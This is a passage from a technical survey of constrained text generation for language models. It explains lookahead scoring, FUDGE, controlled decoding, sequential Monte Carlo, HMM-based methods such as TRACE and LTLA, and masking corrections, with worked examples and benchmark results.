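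$$f(x_{\le t}) = \log p(x_{\le t}) + \lambda_1 \max_a \frac{|\hat a|}{|a|} + \lambda_2 \max_a \max_{t'} \log p(a \text{ starts at } t' \mid x_{<t'})$$

where $a$ ranges over the required phrases that are still missing. The first term favours text that is probable under the base model. The second gives partial credit for a phrase already under way, with $\hat a$ standing for the part written so far. If the phrase is "apple tree" and the text ends in "apple", the credit is one half.

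The last term is the lookahead. The program extends the candidate by $\ell$ tokens, in the simplest version by always taking the most probable next token. At each position $t'$ in the extension, it checks the base model's probability for the missing phrase, and it keeps the highest value. In the paper's example, the sentence must contain "snow". The base model gives "summer" a higher probability than "winter" as the next word, but "snow" becomes much more probable in the continuation after "winter", so "winter" gets the higher score.

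Because the score uses probabilities instead of counting successes, a single continuation is informative even if "snow" never appears in it. But the score reflects only that one continuation. It also uses only the highest probability for any one phrase, so when several keywords are missing, it reflects the easiest one and ignores the rest. And since the method searches for a high-scoring text instead of sampling, it is not designed to sample from the conditional distribution.

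Lu and colleagues tested it with an unmodified GPT-2 on writing questions that had to contain given keywords. Coverage, the share of keywords that appeared, was 90.6% for the same search without lookahead and 100% with it. On CommonGen, a benchmark of sentences that must combine everyday concepts, coverage rose only from 96.7% to 97.1%, but human raters' overall score rose from 2.50 to 2.70 out of 3. Searching over several continuations, or sampling them, gave similar results to following the single most probable one. Looking further ahead helped up to about five to seven tokens and then made the output worse, probably because a long chain of most-probable tokens poorly predicts what the search will write.

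Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, dispensed with continuations altogether. They put the constraint into words, such as "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill", and measured how probable a language model finds that wording immediately after the prefix. Writing $w$ for the wording and $|w|$ for its length in tokens, their future constraint satisfaction score is

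$$R(x_{\le t}, w) = \frac{\log p(w \mid x_{\le t})}{|w|}$$

The program ranks candidates by $\log p(x_{\le t}) + \lambda R$, again with beam search. For keyword constraints, it also adds the keywords' tokens to the candidate list so that the top-$k$ cut can't remove them.

This method needs no training and works for any constraint that can be stated in a sentence. But it scores a prefix by the probability that a model would write the description after it, and assumes that this score rises and falls with the probability that the finished text will match the description. Tu and colleagues found that the score usually ranked complete sentences correctly but was much less accurate on unfinished ones.

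The score was still accurate enough to help. It raised Falcon-40B-Instruct's keyword coverage on CommonGen to 97.6%, from 88.7% when the program always took the most probable token. In a toxicity test on 1,000 prompts, the measured probability of toxic output from Falcon-7B-Instruct fell from 0.215 to 0.125. The text also became more repetitive, as the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.843 to 0.762.

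### Training a prefix scorer

A prefix scorer is a model trained to predict the final constraint score from unfinished text. To train one, *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) starts with finished texts labeled for whether they have the desired attribute, cuts each text at every position, and gives each prefix the label of the full text, so a 50-token text yields 50 training examples. During generation, the program runs the resulting classifier on each candidate token and multiplies the token's base probability by the classifier's output. This is the exact rule with a prediction in place of the true probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. To save time, Yang and Klein consider only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

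Copying the final label onto every prefix may look careless, since the first three words of a toxic comment are usually harmless. But the predictor sees many texts with similar openings, and it does best by predicting their average label. For a prediction $V$ and a final label $r$ that varies from one continuation to another, the expected squared error is

$$E[(V - r)^2] = (V - E[r])^2 + \text{Var}(r)$$

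The variance doesn't depend on the prediction, so the error is smallest when $V$ equals $E[r]$. If the training texts are samples from the base model, $E[r]$ is the future satisfaction probability. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Each training text is in effect a rollout from each of its prefixes, and the network pools the results across similar prefixes.

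If the training texts come from elsewhere, the scorer learns how those texts tend to end. For example, Yang and Klein trained a formality predictor on human sentences about entertainment and music, and used it to steer translations of informal Spanish conversations. Steering can cause the same problem by itself, because it pushes the text towards prefixes that the base model seldom writes and the scorer has seldom seen.

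Rare constraints are hard for prefix scorers too, because the training data may contain no successes. Yang and Klein had a program complete 154 Shakespeare couplets, given the first line of each. The second line had to have ten syllables, keep the meter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. Their training set of ten million GPT-2 texts contained practically no correct couplets, so a single predictor for the whole constraint would have had almost no successes to learn from. They trained separate predictors for meter, rhyme and sentence ending, each common enough by itself, and added the log-probabilities. This treats the three properties as independent given the prefix, which is only roughly true.

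FUDGE succeeded on 44% of the couplets, compared with none for the base model and 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE could have written "clear", but that would have been too early. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" at the end of the line. More than half of the attempts still failed, and Yang and Klein suggest adding a step in which a program checks the finished text and tries again.

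#### The value function and the Bellman identity

Mudgal and colleagues extend the approach to any numerical reward $r$ for a finished text. They define the value of a prefix as the expected reward if the base model finishes the text:

$$V(x_{\le t}) = E[\,r(x) \mid x_{\le t}\,]$$

If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the value is the future satisfaction probability.

Values at neighbouring positions have to agree. The value of an unfinished prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and the value of a finished text is its reward. This is the Bellman identity:

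$$V(x_{\le t}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x_{\le t})\, V(x_{\le t}, z)$$

In the two-token example, averaging the values of *a* and *b* this way gives the base rate, 0.059, as the value before the first token.

The identity gives a second way to train a scorer, which Mudgal and colleagues call CD-Q. At each position in a training text, they compute the identity's right-hand side from the network's current predictions for every possible next token. They hold the result fixed as a target and move the network's prediction for the prefix closer to it. At the end of the text, the target is the actual reward. The training texts don't have to come from the base model, because the right-hand side already weights the predictions by the base model's probabilities.

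A FUDGE-style target is the outcome of a single continuation, so it is correct on average but noisy. The CD-Q target is smoother because it averages over all next tokens, but at first it is made up of the network's own inaccurate predictions. Reliable targets are initially available only at the ends of texts, and training gradually extends them to earlier tokens. In an experiment that used response length as the reward, Mudgal and colleagues found that the FUDGE-style scorer's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's.

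#### Exponential tilting and exact conditioning

Mudgal and colleagues then choose the next-token distribution that maximises $\lambda$ times the expected gain in value, minus the KL divergence from the base model's next-token distribution. The solution is

$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; e^{\lambda V(x_{\le t})}$$

Exact conditioning multiplies each candidate's base probability by $V$ itself, so the relative change between two candidates depends on the ratio of their values rather than the difference, as it does under the exponential rule. If one candidate has a value of 0.05 and another 0.001, exact conditioning raises the first's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 50, while the exponential rule with $\lambda = 8$ raises it by a factor of only about 1.5. Exact conditioning also eliminates any candidate with a value of zero, from which success is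 impossible, whereas the exponential rule leaves that candidate's base probability unchanged before rescaling.

The two-token example shows the effect of $\lambda$ when the values are perfectly accurate:

| Rule | Texts that start with *b* | Texts that meet the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Base model ($\lambda = 0$) | 10% | 5.9% |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 1$ | 15% | 13% |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 8$ | 85% | 99.5% |
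| Exponential, $\lambda = 20$ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Exact conditioning | 85% | 100% |

With $\lambda = 8$, the exponential rule happens to match exact conditioning at the first token. A larger $\lambda$ makes failures rarer but removes nearly all the texts that start with *a*, which should make up 15% of the output. For a longer text, no single value of $\lambda$ would match exact conditioning at every step.

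The reward can also be the logarithm of a constraint score $c$. Mudgal and colleagues give the example of the log-probability that a response is safe. With a logarithmic reward and $\lambda = 1$, the multiplier is $e^{E[\log c]}$, the geometric mean of the final scores, whereas exact conditioning on a graded score uses the ordinary mean. If half of a prefix's continuations score 0.98 and half score 0.02, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.14. The rule therefore penalises prefixes with uncertain outcomes more heavily than exact conditioning does.

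The mismatch comes from taking the average before the exponential. A common target in reinforcement learning weights each finished text by $p(x)e^{\lambda r(x)}$. The exact multiplier for that target is $E[e^{\lambda r}]$, which equals $1 + V(e^\lambda - 1)$ for a pass/fail reward. This multiplier increases linearly with $V$, and sampling with it approaches exact conditioning as $\lambda$ grows. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenwise objective is more restrictive than the whole-text objective.

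The exponential rule has a practical advantage because a developer can adjust $\lambda$ to trade constraint satisfaction against closeness to the base model. FUDGE allows something similar by multiplying the predictor's logits by a constant, but Yang and Klein don't do this and point out that it departs from Bayes' rule.

Mudgal and colleagues used the tokenwise rule to try to make dialogue more helpful and harmless, but it brought little improvement over the methods they compared it with. The scorers may be part of the reason. When comparing complete responses, the scorers picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Using the same scorers to choose between blocks of several tokens worked much better, and the section on cost compares that variant with best-of-N.

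### Sequential Monte Carlo

A program that builds one text at a time can't undo a bad early choice. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead extends $N$ partial texts in parallel and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the better ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed using it to enforce constraints on large language models. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) developed it for code and other structured output.

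The partial texts are called particles, and each has a weight that starts at 1. Loula and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Extend each particle by one token, using masking to exclude tokens that a grammar forbids.
2. Multiply its weight by the total base probability of the tokens that masking allowed. If a slower check is available, such as running the program written so far, multiply also by the ratio of the new check score to the old one.
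3. Resample by drawing $N$ particles from the current set, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Then make all the weights equal.

The weights correct the distortion that masking causes. In the two-token example, masking makes nine out of ten particles start with *a* on average. After masking forces "good" as the second token, each particle that starts with *a* has a weight of 0.01 and each that starts with *b* has a weight of 0.5. With nine *a* particles and one *b* particle, "*b* good" holds $0.5/(0.5 + 9 \times 0.01)$ of the total weight, or 85%, which is its share under exact conditioning.

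The correction works only for texts that are among the particles. In 35% of runs, all ten particles start with *a*, so no weighting can recover "*b* good". Averaged over all runs, ten particles return "*b* good" 57% of the time, compared with 10% for masking alone and 85% for exact conditioning. A hundred particles return it about 84% of the time.

#### Loss of diversity

Resampling concentrates computation on promising prefixes, but it also creates duplicates. After several rounds, all the particles may descend from one early prefix and share its opening words. If that prefix was a mistake, the program has lost its alternatives. To limit this, Loula and colleagues resample only when the weights have become very uneven, which they measure by the effective sample size:

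$$\hat N = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $N$ when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single particle holds all the weight. They resample when it falls below a threshold such as $N/3$. In the example with nine particles of one kind and one of the other, it is only 1.4, so the ten texts are little more useful than one. But if all ten start with *a*, the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 10, so a high value doesn't prove that the particles include the texts that matter.

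#### How SMC depends on early information

Resampling helps only if the weights are informative before the text is finished. If the base model proposes every token and the verifier can score only complete texts, all the weights stay equal until the end. SMC then amounts to drawing $N$ complete texts and picking one with probability proportional to its score. With a pass/fail verifier, this is best-of-N with a random choice among the passing texts.

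The number of samples needed without resampling is also similar. Loula and colleagues cite a theorem that this number grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the proposal distribution. When the base model proposes the texts, that divergence is the logarithm of one over the base rate, so the number of samples grows in proportion to one over the base rate.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a prefix scorer, which they call a twist function, to supply the missing early information. They prove that the ideal twist is proportional to the prefix's expected final score and satisfies the same recursion as the value function. Each time a particle gains a token, the method multiplies its weight by the ratio of the new prediction to the previous one. In their illustration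 with book reviews that must be positive, openings heading towards praise are copied and the others are dropped.

At the last token, the program replaces the scorer's prediction with the verifier's actual score. The earlier predictions cancel, so the total weight depends only on the base model and the verifier. A poor scorer therefore makes the method less efficient but doesn't change the distribution it approaches as $N$ grows. In FUDGE, however, the scorer's errors affect the output no matter how much computation the developer adds.

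#### Results on code, molecules and sentence structure

Loula and colleagues tested SMC on generating database queries, goal descriptions for a planning program, drug-like molecules, and Python code for data science. They ran the slower checks on unfinished output. For Python, they executed the lines completed so far on a test case and looked for errors.

The most informative comparison is with a version that applied the same checks and weights only at the end. Full SMC matched or beat that version with a tenth as many particles on three of the four tasks, and did better on planning goals with a fifth as many. Adding resampling raised accuracy on every task except database queries, where it made no significant difference. The slower checks brought large gains on the other three tasks, while correcting for masking brought only modest gains.

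A constraint on ordinary sentences gave an even larger improvement. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) combined SMC with a program that tracks whether each new token fits a required grammatical structure. The F1 score, which measures the match with that structure out of 100, rose from 12.31 to about 93 for GPT2-large and from 35.33 to about 93 for Llama3-8B, with no loss of fluency. This constraint suits SMC well because the program can check it as each token arrives.

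#### Adding rollouts to SMC

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) combines SMC with rollouts instead of a trained scorer. It proves that weights based only on the reward so far carry an extra error, which depends on how far the expected future reward differs from 1. Estimating the expected future reward with $J$ rollouts replaces this error with one that shrinks in proportion to $1/J$.

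Their program extends 16 particles in blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics and science, because looking ahead at every step would take a lot of computation. It weights each block by a reward for the text so far. For code, the reward comes from running unit tests and checking the syntax. For the other subjects, it comes from a model trained to judge partial solutions. The program resamples when the effective sample size drops too low.

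The program uses lookahead only after resampling, on duplicated particles with a low reward. It drafts a replacement for the particle's last block, then runs two rollouts from the old version and two from the new one. The probability of accepting the replacement rises with the ratio of the new version's rollout estimate to the old one's, and also depends on the rewards and base probabilities of the two blocks. This is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way to change a sample while preserving its target distribution. The step also restores some of the diversity that resampling removes.

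The tests measure whether programs and answers are correct, and none of them involves a text constraint such as toxicity or topic. HumanEval consists of programming tasks, MATH500 of mathematics problems and GPQA of science questions. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Benchmark | Best-of-N | SMC, reward so far only | SMC with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 60.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
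| | MATH500 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| | GPQA | 28.2 | 32.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 51.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| | MATH500 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| | GPQA | 34.3 | 38.4 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | HumanEval | 43.3 | 62.8 | 78.1 |
| | MATH500 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| | GPQA | 33.8 | 38.8 | 42.4 |

The lookahead version beats best-of-N in every row, by between 8 and 35 percentage points. But Markovic-Voronov and colleagues took the best-of-N figures from earlier work. In their own test of how accuracy grows with the number of tokens, on 82 of the HumanEval tasks, they ranked the best-of-N candidates by the base model's probability rather than by the verifier. Best-of-N levelled off at 73%, while SMC with lookahead reached 94%. With access to the same unit tests, best-of-N could have kept a program that passed them, and would probably have done much better. The comparison therefore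 doesn't separate the benefit of looking ahead from that of having a verifier.

Comparing the last two columns avoids that problem, because both versions of SMC used the same rewards and the same number of particles. The version with lookahead scores 9 to 15 points higher on HumanEval, 3 to 9 on MATH500 and 4 to 6 on GPQA. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit lookahead with these gains, but the simpler version also lacks the Metropolis–Hastings step. Some of the improvement may come from generating a new block for weak duplicates, which would help even if the program judged that block only by its immediate reward. Testing a version that kept the replacement step but left out the rollouts would show how much the lookahead itself contributes.

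## Exact lookahead with simpler models, and constraints set by formal rules

Rollouts and prefix scorers both estimate how the base model would finish a text. Another approach looks ahead with a simpler model that imitates the base model, because the simpler model's probability of satisfying the constraint can be computed exactly. The method multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by the simpler model's probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if that token is chosen. When a formal rule defines the constraint, the same calculation can guarantee that every output complies.

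### Hidden Markov models

The simpler model is usually a hidden Markov model, or HMM. At each position, an HMM is in one of $h$ hidden states. It draws a token from a distribution that depends only on the current state, then moves to a new state that also depends only on the current one. The joint probability of a text $x$ and a sequence of states $z$ is

$$p(x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid z_i)\,p(z_i \mid z_{i-1})$$

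where $p(z_1 \mid z_0)$ stands for the starting probability of the first state.

The model consists of three tables: the probability of starting in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the probability of each token in each state. With 4,096 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the tables hold about 222 million numbers.

The state contains all the information from earlier tokens that the model uses to predict later ones, so all prefixes that lead to the same state have the same probability distribution over continuations. This makes the sum over continuations manageable.

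To build an HMM that imitates GPT-2 Large, Weng and colleagues sampled ten million texts from the model and fitted the HMM's three tables to them. This step, called distillation, happens once per base model. It does not use the constraint, so the same HMM works for any constraint a developer adds later.

### TRACE

An exact calculation also needs a verifier with a simple structure. TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, uses a verifier that gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of the tokens in the text:

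$$p(C \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)$$

To find the weights, they score sample texts with a stronger verifier and minimise the squared difference between the logarithm of its score and the sum of the log weights. Using logarithms gives more weight to errors on low-scoring texts. Predicting 0.5 for a text that should score 0.1 gives a loss 7.5 times as large as predicting 0.5 for one that should score 0.9.

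Let $B_t(z)$ be the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position $t$, given that the HMM is in state $z$ at position $t$. At the end of the text no tokens remain, so $B_n(z) = 1$. The earlier values follow by working backwards:

$$B_t(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z)\left[\sum_{x} p(x \mid z')\,w(x)\right] B_{t+1}(z')$$

The bracket is the average weight of a token drawn in state $z'$. Each step takes at most a few hundred million multiplications for an HMM of the size above, however many continuations there are. The values of $B$ don't depend on the prefix, so the program computes them once, before it generates anything.

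During generation, the program keeps track of how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. For each candidate token it computes

$$p_{\text{hmm}}(C \mid x_{\le t}) = \prod_{i \le t} w(x_i) \sum_{z} p_{\text{hmm}}(z_t = z \mid x_{\le t})\, B_t(z)$$

and multiplies the base model's probability for the token by the result.

#### A two-state example

Suppose an HMM has two states, "calm" and "heated", and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. Its vocabulary has three words:

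| Word | Probability when calm | Probability when heated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| listen | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| idiot | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The average weight of a word is 1 in the calm state and $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ in the heated state. With one word left, the recursion gives $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$ from the calm state and $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.64$ from the heated one. With two words left, it gives

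$$0.9 \times 1 \times 0.96 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.64 = 0.9024$$

from the calm state and, by the same steps, 0.4416 from the heated state.

Now let the program choose the first word of a three-word text, with both states equally likely at the start. If the word is "thanks", the HMM was calm with probability $0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 8/9$, and the estimate is $\frac{8}{9} \times 0.9024 + \frac{1}{9} \times 0.4416 = 0.851$. The other rows follow in the same way, except that "idiot" also brings its own weight of 0.2:

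| First word | Base model | Chance that the state is heated | Expected final score | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 0.40 | 11% | 0.851 | 53% |
| listen | 0.50 | 67% | 0.595 | 46% |
| idiot | 0.10 | 100% | 0.088 | 1.4% |

"Listen" is harmless and has the full weight of 1. It still falls behind "thanks", because the HMM associates it with texts that turn abusive. Without lookahead, multiplying the base probabilities by the words' own weights would keep "listen" the most likely word, at 54%.

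#### The two approximations

TRACE computes lookahead exactly for an HMM, but it uses the HMM in place of the base model and a product of weights in place of the real verifier. Weng and colleagues tested both substitutions.

They compared two HMMs for the language model Gemma-2B, one trained on one million samples and the other on ten million. The larger training set lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.195 to 0.189. They conclude that the quality of the HMM matters a great deal, but this difference is small compared with the drop from 0.359 to 0.195 that even the weaker HMM achieved.

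The verifier is a much cruder approximation. Its cross-entropy loss against the stronger verifier's scores, where lower is better, was 0.386 for toxicity, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. For political content, the losses were 0.0064 and 0.0003. The verifier multiplies token weights, so word order doesn't affect its score, and it can't represent a remark that is snarky as a whole when none of its words are. It also penalises length, since no weight exceeds 1. If the weights average about 0.99, a text of 20 tokens scores about 0.82 and one of 100 tokens about 0.37.

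TRACE nevertheless produced less toxic text than FUDGE, whose neural prefix scorer doesn't have this limitation. Weng and colleagues infer that exact lookahead with a simple verifier can beat rough lookahead with a good one. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because they took FUDGE's results from earlier work and fitted TRACE's weights to scores from Perspective API, the same service they used to measure the outputs' toxicity.

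The clearer advantage is flexibility. A new constraint needs only a new set of weights, and a program can enforce two constraints together by multiplying their weights token by token, if the constraints are independent given the text. Weng and colleagues fitted weights for 76 fictional and historical characters from about 300 question-and-answer pairs each. They used the same classifier to steer the outputs and to score how well they matched each character, so the high scores show that the steering worked but not that a reader would recognise the character.

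### A better reading of the prefix

An HMM's small memory also limits how much information it can carry over from the prefix. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, give the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" and "game" much less likely as the next word, but their HMM's predictions barely changed. They also prove that the information a prefix can pass to its continuation is at most the logarithm of the number of states, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states.

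Their method, LTLA (Learning to Look Ahead), uses the HMM to model the future text and the base model to encode the prefix. The base model already computes an internal representation of the prefix to predict the next token. LTLA adds one small trained layer that turns this representation into probabilities for the hidden states. The 12-bit limit still holds, but the state now reflects information the base model has extracted from the text.

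The program runs the added layer once per step, on the prefix without the candidate token, and then uses an ordinary HMM update to account for each candidate. Otherwise it would have to run the base model once for every token in the vocabulary. The HMM's tables stay fixed, so the program can still compute the backward values in advance. A network that predicted a new HMM for every prefix would be more flexible, but the program would have to repeat the backward calculation at every step.

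Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested how well LTLA imitates the base model by measuring LTLA's perplexity on the base model's own continuations. It was 10 to 15% lower than a standard HMM's, and 60% lower for the next token. The gain shrinks later in the continuation, where LTLA's predictions still depend on a single hidden state.

### Finite automata

Many formal rules can be written as a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. A DFA reads a text one token at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. The current state and the next token determine the next state. The text meets the constraint if the DFA ends in an accepting state. For example, the rule "the text must contain *thanks*" needs only two states. The DFA starts in "not yet", moves to the accepting state "seen" when it reads *thanks*, and stays there.

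An HMM and a DFA combine easily because both have a finite memory. The program tracks pairs, with $z$ for the state of the HMM and $s$ for the state of the DFA. Let $U_t(z, s)$ be the probability, under the HMM, that a text in this position will end in an accepting state. It is 1 or 0 at the end of the text, depending on $s$, and before that

$$U_t(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{x} p(x \mid z')\, U_{t+1}(z', \delta(s, x))$$

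where $\delta(s, x)$ is the DFA's next state after it reads $x$. Averaging $U_t$ over the hidden states gives the future satisfaction probability. As with TRACE, the program can fill in the whole table before generation. LTLA takes this procedure from Ctrl-G, a 2024 algorithm for standard HMMs.

In the earlier example, "thanks" appears within the next two words with probability 0.88 from the calm state and 0.32 from the heated state. If only one word remains and "thanks" hasn't appeared, every other word gets a value of zero, so the program has to write "thanks".

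The guarantee comes from these zeros. The HMM can misjudge how likely success is, which affects the choice among the permitted tokens, but a token that makes success impossible always gets a probability of zero. The guarantee holds if at least one valid text fits within the length limit, the HMM gives every valid text some probability, and no other step, such as a top-$k$ cut, removes the necessary tokens. TRACE has no such guarantee for toxicity, because weights above zero only make a token less likely.

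#### Results on keyword constraints

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested LTLA on CommonGen, the benchmark of sentences that must combine given concepts. They used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the benchmark's sentences without the keywords as input. The last column is a measure of overlap with sentences that people wrote:

| Method | Satisfaction rate | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 0.246 |
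| A\*esque (Lu and colleagues) | 98.8% | 0.282 |
| Standard HMM with a DFA | 100% | 0.290 |
| LTLA with a DFA | 100% | 0.321 |

FUDGE and A\*esque used base models trained with the keywords as input, which should have made the task easier. The 98.8% for A\*esque is higher than the 97.1% keyword coverage that Lu and colleagues reported on CommonGen, so the two evaluations must have differed.

The perfect scores come from the DFA, so a much worse HMM would have achieved them too. The last column reflects the quality of the lookahead, and LTLA beats the standard HMM there because it chooses better among the valid sentences. Both methods used beam search and kept the sentence with the highest probability under the base model, so these figures don't measure how closely either one samples from the conditional distribution.

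### Correcting the distortion of masking

Ordinary masking is much more common because it does not require a simpler model that approximates the base model. In effect, it sets the probability of eventually satisfying the constraint to 1 for every permitted token and to 0 for the rest, which causes the distortion described earlier.

Park and colleagues show how this can keep a model from following its prompt. They prompted Mixtral for strings ending in 1 and masked its output with the five-digit grammar from the earlier example, which allows only 00000 after an initial 0. Masking reduced the share of strings ending in 1 from about 90% to 30%. About half the time, the model began with 0 and then had to write 00000.

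Their remedy, ASAp, uses its earlier samples to improve its estimates. It starts with masking's estimate of 1 for every prefix that the grammar permits. After generating a text, it replaces the estimate for each prefix of that text with the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Tokens that the grammar forbids count as zero, so the estimates fall towards the true values and never drop below them.

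If all 32 five-digit binary strings are equally likely, masking starts with 0 half the time. After generating 00000, ASAp records that the alternative to each of the last four digits was forbidden and had probability 1/2. It then lowers its estimate of the probability that a string starting with 0 will satisfy the constraint from 1 to 1/16. From then on, it starts with 0 with probability 1/17, which is exactly correct.

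One visit is enough here because only one valid string starts with 0. A realistic grammar has an enormous number of prefixes, and ASAp corrects only those it has visited. Its outputs always follow the grammar if they finish. However, Park and colleagues prove that they match the conditional distribution only in the limit of many samples, and the first sample is no better than one drawn with masking.

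#### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

Masking also has to check every token in the vocabulary at each step, often more than 100,000. That is practical for grammars, which a program can process in advance, but not for a rule that requires running a simulation. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) avoid most of these checks in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. Their program draws a token from the base model and checks only that one. If it fails, the program removes it and draws again from the rest. Removing forbidden tokens doesn't change the relative probabilities of the permitted ones, so the first token to pass is an exact draw from the masked distribution. In their tests on pattern matching, this typically took two or three checks.

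The shortcut does not compute $Z$, the total base probability of the permitted tokens, which masking also computes at no extra effort. Sequential Monte Carlo needs $Z$ to correct the distortion, because a small $Z$ indicates that the text has reached a dead end. Lipkin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that no word may be longer than five letters. A model that has written "a 30-yr fixed mortg" has not yet broken the rule, but almost all of its likely continuations are forbidden.

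To estimate $Z$, the program keeps drawing until a second token passes, and computes

$$\hat Z = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1}$$

where $\psi$ is the total base probability of the tokens it rejected before the first success, and $n$ is the number of rejections in both rounds. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average, which is all that sequential Monte Carlo requires.

A single estimate can still be far from the true value. Suppose "good" has a probability of 0.01, one other word has the remaining 0.99, and only "good" is permitted. The estimate is then 0.005 in 99% of cases, 0.5 in just under 1%, and 1 in the remaining 0.01%. These average to the true value of 0.01.

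The method works with any rule that a program can check on unfinished text. With enough particles, its output approaches the conditional distribution, as long as the check never rejects a token that could still lead to a valid text. This isn't guaranteed with few particles, and the method doesn't ensure that a text finishes within its length limit.

Lipkin and colleagues compared it with drawing ten complete texts and returning a random one that passes, which is best-of-N with a pass/fail verifier. The base model was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The figures are average scores out of 100:

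| Task | One ordinary sample | One sample, masked distribution | Ten complete texts, verified | Sequential Monte Carlo, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| JSON documents | 68.3 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 90.3 |
| Planning goals | 3.2 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 52.8 |
| Drug-like molecules | 15.0 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 56.8 |
| Pattern matching | 57.0 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 99.0 |

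Sequential Monte Carlo is clearly ahead on planning goals and pattern matching, even with half as many texts. The two methods are about level on database queries and molecules. On pattern matching, a single masked sample does as well as five corrected particles, because that task's check allows a prefix only if it has a valid completion.

Best-of-10 reached only 78% on pattern matching, although a base rate of 57% on every pattern would have given over 99.9%. The model probably produced almost no matches for some patterns.

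### Finishing within a token budget

Masking permits a token if a valid text of any length could follow. A model writing JSON can therefore keep opening new braces until it reaches its length limit, leaving them all unclosed. A rule that requires a keyword has the same problem. Because the keyword could always come later, masking only prevents the model from stopping before it appears. According to Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, the widely used masking tools Outlines and XGrammar share this weakness, as does constrained output in OpenAI's API.

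Their remedy is a mask that accounts for the remaining token budget. Before generation, the program works backwards from the automaton's accepting states and marks which states can still reach one in the number of tokens left. During generation, it permits a token only if it leads to a marked state. If three braces are open and three tokens remain, each of them must be a closing brace, assuming that every brace is a separate token.

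Every output then meets the constraint within the budget, provided that the rule is a finite automaton and at least one valid text is short enough. In a test on generating function calls, Dang and colleagues used both masks inside sequential Monte Carlo with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Output format | Ordinary mask, 4 particles | Ordinary mask, 16 particles | Budget-aware mask |
|---|---|---|---|
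| JSON | 95.26% | 95.40% | 100% |
| Python-like | 98.12% | 99.20% | 100% |

Using four times as many particles hardly reduced the JSON failures, while the budget-aware mask eliminated them with almost no overhead. But the mask only checks whether the output can still be completed as valid JSON within the budget. If a model has used most of its budget on an unnecessary field, the mask will make it close the brackets in time, and the result may be valid JSON with the important argument missing.

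Dang and colleagues also multiply the automaton by an HMM, much as Ctrl-G does, to take likely continuations into account when choosing tokens. With a single particle, this didn't improve the accuracy of function calls, which was 66.5% with a large HMM and 66.4% with ordinary masking. With 16 particles, accuracy rose to 71.6%, compared with 69.7% for masking. A much smaller HMM reached 71.5%, so sequential Monte Carlo seems to make up for most of the weaknesses of an HMM that imitates the language model poorly.

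### Rules that need more than a small automaton

A DFA's state must record everything about the text so far that might matter later, and for some rules this takes a huge number of states. For example, a rule might require the names Alice and Bob to occur exactly 20 positions apart, in either order, somewhere in the text. The state must then record whether each of the last 20 tokens was Alice, Bob or something else, which takes $3^{20}$ states, or about 3.5 billion.

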